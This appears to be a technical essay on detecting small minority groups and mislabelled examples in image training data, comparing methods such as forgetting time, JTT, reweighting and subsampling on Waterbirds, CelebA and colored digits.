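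With noise in all the training data, kNN-RAD loses much of its advantage. END then does better, with 81.8% accuracy at 30% noise, although the two methods' results come from separate experiments.

A vote among the $k$ nearest neighbors can also erase a small minority. An example keeps its label only if more than $k/2$ of those neighbors share it, so a small group whose neighbors are mostly landbirds on land can lose its labels. More label noise calls for a larger $k$, which averages out random errors better but makes small groups more likely to be outvoted.

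### How fast a network forgets

In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) study what happens to memorized examples when training moves on to other data. They train a network on one half of the dataset until it fits every example, then continue training on the other half. For each first-half example, they record the epoch after which the network never classifies it correctly again.

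The network forgets mislabelled examples quickly, because the second half contains many similar examples with the right label. It forgets rare examples slowly, because little in the second half contradicts them. For linear models, Maini and colleagues prove that partway through the second stage, the model already predicts the right label for a mislabelled example and still classifies a rare one correctly. If training continues indefinitely, the model forgets both.

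They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random mislabelled example ranks ahead of a random correctly labelled one. On CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, forgetting time had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.74 for the epoch at which the network learned the example for good. The network's average confidence over the first stage did about as well as forgetting time on CIFAR-10 (0.95), and the share of first-stage epochs with a correct answer did better on CIFAR-100 (0.90, compared with 0.87 for forgetting time). A ranking that combined learning and forgetting times scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on CIFAR-100.

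Combining learning time and forgetting time also makes sense for finding groups. In a version of CIFAR-100 with subclasses of 32 to 500 images, the network took longer to learn smaller subclasses, but their size had little to do with how quickly it forgot them. Among examples that the network learns late, those it forgets slowly are therefore more likely to be rare, and those it forgets quickly are more likely to be mislabelled.

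But the proof's notion of a rare example does not quite fit a minority defined by a shortcut. The proof assumes that the rare example's group is absent from the second half and that different groups have perpendicular features, so nothing in the second half pushes the network away from the rare example's label. A waterbird on land shares its background with about 1,750 landbirds in the other half, all of which push the network towards "landbird". When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from airplanes, airplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones were among the first images it forgot. These images contradict the shortcut but are correctly labelled, so judging by forgetting time would wrongly flag them as mislabelled.

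### What another member can confirm

The members of a minority share a core feature, so a model can learn it from some of them and use it to recognize others. One can train a model on half of the suspected waterbirds on land, together with ordinary landbirds on land, and test it on the other half. If the suspected birds really are waterbirds, the model should recognize many of them by their bills or feet. If they are landbirds with random label errors, nothing distinguishes them from the correctly labelled landbirds, and the model should do no better than chance.

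To count as a memorized minority, the suspect examples must share a feature that separates them from correctly labelled examples with the same shortcut. Similarity to each other is not enough. *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (2022) clusters examples by the gradient of their loss, to find groups and detect outliers at the same time. In a logistic regression, that gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the input. Mislabelled landbirds on land have similar inputs and similar errors, so they could form a cluster of their own.

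The test weakens as the group shrinks. When we compare one suspect with the average of $m$ others, averaging preserves the shared feature and shrinks the individual details by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$. If those details are much larger than the shared feature, a match stands out about 3.3 times less clearly with 5 members than with 56. The members of a small group may also be too varied to show a consistent pattern. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) evaluated SpRAy, a method that clusters maps of the image regions behind each prediction. Its group labels were only 20% accurate for the worst minority group, possibly for this reason.

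The test fails when label errors are systematic, because those errors share a pattern too. Waterbirds contains such errors. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) traced mislabelled landbirds in it to similar species names. A species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) probably shows the same errors. It labels the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as water birds, but the Green-tailed Towhee as a land bird. All three mislabelled species have "tern" in their names, so a text search for terns, which are seabirds, may have caused the mistake.

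A model can learn from such errors that meadowlarks are waterbirds, because other meadowlarks have the same wrong label. The test set has the same labels, so the model's wrong answers count as correct. If the source collection's 200 species are about equally common, these three make up roughly 7% of the test images labelled "waterbird".

Other datasets also have systematic labelling errors. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) found wrong labels on 12.3% of ImageNet's wildlife images. Most bird classes had error rates below 5%, while 40% of reptile classes had rates above 25%. The audit attributes the errors partly to annotators' inexperience, which would tend to make them repeat the same confusions.

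Jo and colleagues tested a severe case by flipping labels only within the minority groups. As the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 60%, kNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. At 60%, about 34 of the 56 waterbirds on land are labelled "landbird", so even a majority vote among true members of the group gives the wrong label.

The paper's own method, POTER, still reached 78.3%, because it compares the training images with a clean validation set that has group labels. Within each class, it finds the closest overall match between the training images and the validation images from minority groups. This gives each training image a score $f_i$, which is low if the image resembles those validation images. The image's weight is proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights differ. With random noise on 30% of all labels, POTER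 reached 85.3% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on CelebA.

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also relies on a group-labelled set. Its method gave almost all mislabelled minority examples a weight close to zero, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly with up to 40% of the labels corrupted. Both methods require that someone has already identified the groups and correctly labelled some of their members. If the reference labels came from the same faulty species list, meadowlarks would be labelled as waterbirds there too, and the check would miss the error.

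## What happens when the group is only a handful of examples?

Suppose a training set has 4,795 images, as Waterbirds does, but only five are exceptions. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from larger groups. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images, and the theorem by Sagawa and colleagues assumes at least 100 exceptions. So the figures below for a group of five are illustrations calculated from stated assumptions, not measurements.

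### A short list with few members on it

If the identification model stops at the right time and gets all five exceptions wrong, along with 1% of the other 4,790 images, the error set contains about 53 images and its precision is about 9%. The 1% rate is not pessimistic, since XRM's runs on Waterbirds flipped at least that share of the majority labels. For a precision of 50%, the model could get only five of the other images wrong, an error rate of 0.1%.

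With 100 copies of each image in the error set, the five exceptions rise from 0.1% to 5% of the final model's training data, and the other 48 mistakes rise to almost half. Those 48 may do little harm if their labels are right, but a label error rate of 1% would be enough to produce all of them.

A person could easily look through 53 images, though. In random order, they would find the first exception after about 9 images on average, compared with about 800 in the full training set. The advantage shrinks as the dataset grows. In one as large as CelebA, 1% of the images is more than 1,600, and a reviewer would look at about 270 before finding the first of five exceptions.

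All this assumes that the model hasn't memorized the five examples yet. Training usually stops when the average loss on validation data is lowest, but that gives almost no indication of whether the model has memorized them, because five examples barely affect an average. In *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks*, Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022) found that networks stopped at this point can already have memorized a detail that occurs in one training image.

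Researchers put a tiny letter "A" in the corner of a single training image, trained a network, and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. Then they took images from a different dataset and added either the same letter or a random patch. If the letter changed the network's output more than random patches did on average, they counted it as memorized. In their first test, on handwritten digits, the network memorized the letter in 8 of 15 runs, compared with none of the 15 runs trained without it. Dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training), altered copies of the training images and batch normalization (rescaling the signals inside the network) did not prevent memorization.

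On the digits, the letter changed the output only about a tenth more than a random patch did. A network can also be sensitive to a detail and still misclassify the image that contains it. So the result shows that stopping at the lowest validation loss doesn't always prevent memorization, but not that an identification model stopped at that point would already get the five exceptions right.

### Holding out five examples

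Held-out predictions don't depend on the stopping point in the same way, and they may work better for a very small group. In a random half split, the model tested on an exception has trained on an average of only two of the other four, so its training did little to discourage the shortcut.

The small example shows this if we add a core feature half as large as the shortcut. With 240 exceptions, each half of the data contains about 120, and a classifier trained on one half gives an exception from the other half a margin of +0.20. It classifies the exception correctly, so the held-out test misses it. With five exceptions, the margin is about -0.56, so the classifier gets the exception wrong and the test finds it.

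All five land in the same half with probability 1/16. The classifier that scores them is then trained on no exceptions, which changes the margin only slightly, to -0.58. But that split rules out training on some of the suspects to test whether the model recognizes the others.

Recall may therefore be very good for a group of five, but precision still falls, because the two classifiers make about as many held-out mistakes on ordinary images as before and there are fewer exceptions to find. At an error rate of 2% on the other images, precision would be 5% even if the test found all five exceptions.

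### Why extra weight may not help

After someone correctly identifies the five examples, the usual next step is to give them more weight, but the final model may just memorize them if it can.

For a linear model that can fit all its training data, extra weight makes no difference in the long run. Sagawa and colleagues rely on a 2004 proof by Rosset and colleagues that reweighted and ordinary logistic loss lead to the same max-margin classifier. Like the fixed shift in MAT, a weight of 100 only subtracts a constant, $\log 100 \approx 4.6$, from an example's margin, and that constant matters less as the margins grow.

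Real networks behave similarly. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 photographs of each, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favor of one class to 256:1 in favor of the other. The weights strongly affected the networks' answers early in training. After enough of the 1,000 epochs, the effect was gone for most weights. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same answer, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. (Each of the 17 was a majority vote of nine networks, which would raise their agreement.)

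The effect also faded when they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognize paraphrases, but only slowly. Engineers normally fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, and its predictions under the most extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. A final model whose training stops early can therefore still benefit from reweighting. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a theoretical account of why the effect fades. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that when training is finite, the benefit depends on how the weights affect the margin and how well they balance the groups.

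Byrd and Lipton found that weight decay restored some of the effect of weighting, while dropout did not. Batch normalization also preserved some of it, though they could not explain why. They weighted whole classes of thousands of images, not small groups inside a class, so their results don't show what would happen with a group of five examples.

The small example gives an idea of how much weight decay could help. With the squared loss and a penalty of strength $\kappa$, $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ copies of an exception pull on the shared weights, such as the shortcut's, as hard as this many majority examples with the same remaining error before memorization:

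$$\frac{\lambda_{\text{up}}\,(s+\kappa)}{\lambda_{\text{up}}\,s+\kappa}$$

Without a penalty, all copies of an exception together count as one majority example, because the classifier uses the exception's own noise to fit the extra copies. With $s$ = 100 and $\kappa$ = 1,000, 100 copies count as 10 majority examples, and no number of copies can count as more than 11. At 100 copies each, the 240 exceptions would count as 2,400 against a majority of 4,555, a substantial correction, but five would count as only 50 against 4,790.

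### Throwing away the majority

Subsampling shrinks every group to the size of the smallest. This changes the solution a large model reaches, because a model that relies on the core feature then has far fewer majority examples to memorize. Byrd and Lipton also found that removing examples from one class had a lasting effect on their networks, but weighting did not.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on a balanced subset of CelebA containing only 3.4% of the training data. Its worst-group error was 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with the reweighted loss. Average error was about the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. Larger models also did better on the worst group after subsampling, whereas they did worse with reweighting.

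But 3.4% of CelebA is still about 5,500 images, and the balanced subset of Waterbirds has 224. If the smallest of four groups has five members, subsampling leaves 20 training examples.

The small example can show how training on few examples hurts accuracy if we let the noise vectors overlap slightly, by giving them random directions in 10,000 dimensions. With a faint core feature of size 0.2, a classifier trained on 224 balanced examples gets about 73% of new examples right. With 20, it gets about 57%, not much better than guessing. It no longer relies on the shortcut, but it has learned almost nothing to use instead. A pretrained network with a clearer core feature would do better, and how much better depends on how well its features already separate the classes. Subsampling also requires knowing, or estimating well, which group every example belongs to.

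### Experiments with few exceptions

In most experiments, researchers report the share of exceptions rather than the number. Nam and colleagues trained on colored digits, where exceptions made up 0.5% to 5% of the data. If they used all 60,000 MNIST training images, even 0.5% is 300 images. Arora and Mazumder (2023) used much smaller training sets in *Hybrid Sample Synthesis-based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting*, with as few as 30 exceptions.

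Their method builds on Learning from Failure. It takes the images with the highest weights as likely exceptions, and blends each of them, pixel by pixel, with an ordinary image of the same class. The final model trains on these hybrids as well as the originals. The accuracies below are for test images on which color and digit are unrelated:

| Exceptions | Training images | Share | Standard training | Learning from Failure | Hybrids |
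|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 600 | 5% | 47.5% | 52.3% | 55.7% |
| 30 | 3,000 | 1% | 39.5% | 43.7% | 48.9% |
| 60 | 1,200 | 5% | 57.0% | 65.6% | 69.1% |
| 60 | 3,000 | 2% | 43.7% | 56.6% | 61.8% |
| 150 | 3,000 | 5% | 58.7% | 68.8% | 74.6% |
| 300 | 60,000 | 0.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | not tested |
| 600 | 60,000 | 1% | 50.3% | 74.0% | not tested |
| 3,000 | 60,000 | 5% | 77.6% | 85.4% | not tested |

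The number of exceptions matters even when their share stays the same. When that share was 1%, Learning from Failure beat standard training by about 24 points with 600 exceptions but by only about 4 points with 30.

The share of exceptions in the data matters too. With 30 exceptions, all three methods did worse on 3,000 images than on 600, and with 60 exceptions they did worse on 3,000 than on 1,200. The larger sets differed only in having more images that follow the shortcut, so the extra data did harm. This is expected if subsampling helps by making the shortcut less attractive.

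A version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 5,000 images comes closer to a group of five. When 1% of its images are exceptions, it has 50 of them, or about five for each of the ten kinds of object. Standard training reached 25.0% accuracy, and Learning from Failure reached 25.3%. Nam and colleagues had reported 20.7% and 41.3% for the same set of corruptions, with 500 exceptions among 50,000 images. So the method's benefit almost disappeared with the smaller dataset, although the share of exceptions was the same.

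Arora and Mazumder think that Learning from Failure overfits the few exceptions that it gives more weight. DebiAN, a method from *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022), alternates between identifying a shortcut and training against it. With 30 exceptions among 3,000 digits, it reached 35.9%, below standard training. Arora and Mazumder suggest that it may have had too few exceptions to identify the shortcut. The experiments don't test either explanation. On the photographs, 5,000 images may also be too few to learn what the objects look like, however the method treats the exceptions.

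The hybrids raised accuracy on this set to 31.7%. Part of that gain may come from pretraining, because Arora and Mazumder first trained their network to recognize how far an image had been rotated. They don't mention this step for the digits, so the digits are a better test of the hybrids. A linear classifier's score for a hybrid is a blend of its scores for the two originals, so once it has memorized both, it also fits the hybrid. The gain on the digits must therefore depend on something a linear classifier lacks, or on limited training time.

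The BFFHQ training set contained 2,000 face photographs, with gender as the shortcut and 100 exceptions to it. Standard training reached 59.9% accuracy, Learning from Failure 59.2% and the hybrids 63.9%. Even a group of 100 was too small for Learning from Failure to show a benefit on real photographs.

In the 0.5% row of colored digits, Learning from Failure still improved accuracy by 28 points, although the 300 exceptions were spread over 90 combinations of digit and wrong color, a little over three images for each. All the exceptions for a digit show the same shapes, so the final model can learn what a "7" looks like from about 30 sevens in nine wrong colors and doesn't need many images of any one combination. Five waterbirds on land are a harder case if the model can't learn the same thing from other exceptions.

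*Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* reports that, despite this gain, Learning from Failure does much worse than other methods on digits with the usual color. Judging by the accuracies that Nam and colleagues published for the 0.5% set, their final model got only about 62% of those digits right, whereas standard training got practically all of them right. On data with the same mix as the training set, average accuracy would therefore fall by more than a third.

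### Measuring accuracy on five examples

Someone who has trained several final models still has to choose one. If a model classifies four of five validation exceptions correctly, its measured accuracy is 80%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{5}} \approx 0.18$$

or 18 percentage points. Even a perfect score proves little. A model that gets 45% of the group wrong would still get all five right about once in 20 tries.

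Comparing many settings makes this worse. Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 50% on the group, and their results are independent. The chance that at least one scores 80% or better on five examples is about 87%, so the model with the best score would mostly be chosen by luck.

Even finding five validation exceptions could be difficult. In a validation set of 1,199 images, about the size of the one for Waterbirds, a group that naturally occurs 5 times in 4,795 images would typically have one or two members, and there is a 29% chance it would have none.

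Liu and colleagues came close to this situation when they tuned JTT on a twentieth of the Waterbirds validation set, about 60 images, and its worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0%. If the validation images have the same mix as the test images, about seven of the 60 showed waterbirds on land. (They attribute the drop to CelebA in the caption, but the table and the text place it on Waterbirds.)

On CelebA, tuning on a twentieth of the validation set did not reduce worst-group accuracy, which was 82.2%, compared with 81.1% for the full set. That twentieth contained 993 images, but only about eight of them would have shown blond men if they were as rare as in the training set. Two groups of similar size therefore led to opposite results, but with one reported result for each dataset, this could easily be chance. Tuning on so few examples sometimes works, but there are too few of them to show whether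 it has.

### When memorizing a rare example is useful

A model may have to memorize examples from a rare group to classify that group accurately. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that this is true for many natural datasets. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as a species of bird photographed from a particular angle. A few are common and many are rare. The learner has no advance information about how common each subpopulation is, and it may be unable to predict a subpopulation's label without training on an example from it.

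In the basic version of his model, all members of a subpopulation are identical and no labels are wrong. The error of any learning method then satisfies

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \sum_{\ell} \tau_\ell\, e_\ell$$

Here $e_\ell$ is the number of subpopulations that occur $\ell$ times in the training set and that the trained model gets wrong. Each counts toward the error with weight $\tau_\ell$, the expected frequency of a subpopulation that occurred $\ell$ times.

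Feldman considers a case with $n = 50{,}000$ training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the $i$-th most common subpopulation has frequency proportional to $1/i$. Getting wrong a subpopulation that appeared once in training adds about $0.47/n$ to the error. About 17% of the training examples are the only one from their subpopulation, so a method that fits none of them would have an error about 7 percentage points higher than necessary.

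By the same formula, errors on a subpopulation that occurred five times add about $4/n$ to the average error, which is less than 0.1 percentage points in a training set of 4,795. A single group of five therefore barely changes the average, so the argument for memorization depends on there being very many such groups.

To extend his argument to groups whose members differ, Feldman assumes that fitting one member also improves predictions for the others. This assumption fails completely in the small example, because the classifier fits each exception through noise that no other image shares. His argument therefore doesn't show that memorizing the five exceptions to the shortcut helps. Memorization helps when the details that a model picks up from a rare image also occur in new images of the same kind.

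Feldman describes later experiments in which he and Chiyuan Zhang found evidence that this happens. Removing memorized examples from several standard image datasets significantly lowered test accuracy. They also found pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set. Removing the training image made the network much worse on the test image but had no significant effect on others.

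This creates a conflict between the two stages of a method such as JTT. The identification model must not fit the five examples, or the error set will miss them. But the final model has to learn from them, and heavy restrictions on memorization would make that harder. JTT uses the same penalty on large weights in both stages, so a value that suits one may not suit the other.

### Hidden or undetectable?

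A learner can't tell from a single example whether it comes from a rare group worth learning or is an outlier that will hardly ever occur again. This is central to Feldman's argument that a learner has to memorize useless examples to be right about the useful ones. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) makes the same point about a learner facing many rare subpopulations. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorization, mislabelled examples are also statistically indistinguishable from useful rare ones during training. Another survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), therefore lists a low rate of label errors among the assumptions of Feldman's result.

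Five examples are better evidence than one only if someone knows that they belong together. A group is hidden if nobody has labelled its members but some measurement could connect them, and undetectable if nothing in the training data separates its members from other unusual or mislabelled images. Five waterbirds on land are probably only hidden, because the training set contains more than a thousand other waterbirds with the same kinds of bills and feet. Five images could be undetectable if their only common feature appears nowhere else and the network can't distinguish it from random detail.

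Collecting more data of the same kind would help with some of these problems but not others. A training set ten times as large would contain about 50 exceptions, but an identification model with an error rate of 1% would also make about ten times as many other mistakes, so precision would still be 9%. However, each exception would have 49 others to resemble instead of 4, so a shared feature would stand out more clearly. The final model would also have more examples to learn from.

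Labels help most when people collect them for the right images. Someone reviewing the 53 images in the error set might notice that several show waterbirds on land, and could then look for more such pictures directly. Reducing the standard error of an 80% accuracy to 5 points takes 64 validation examples from the group. Finding that many by labelling random images would require labelling about 61,000.
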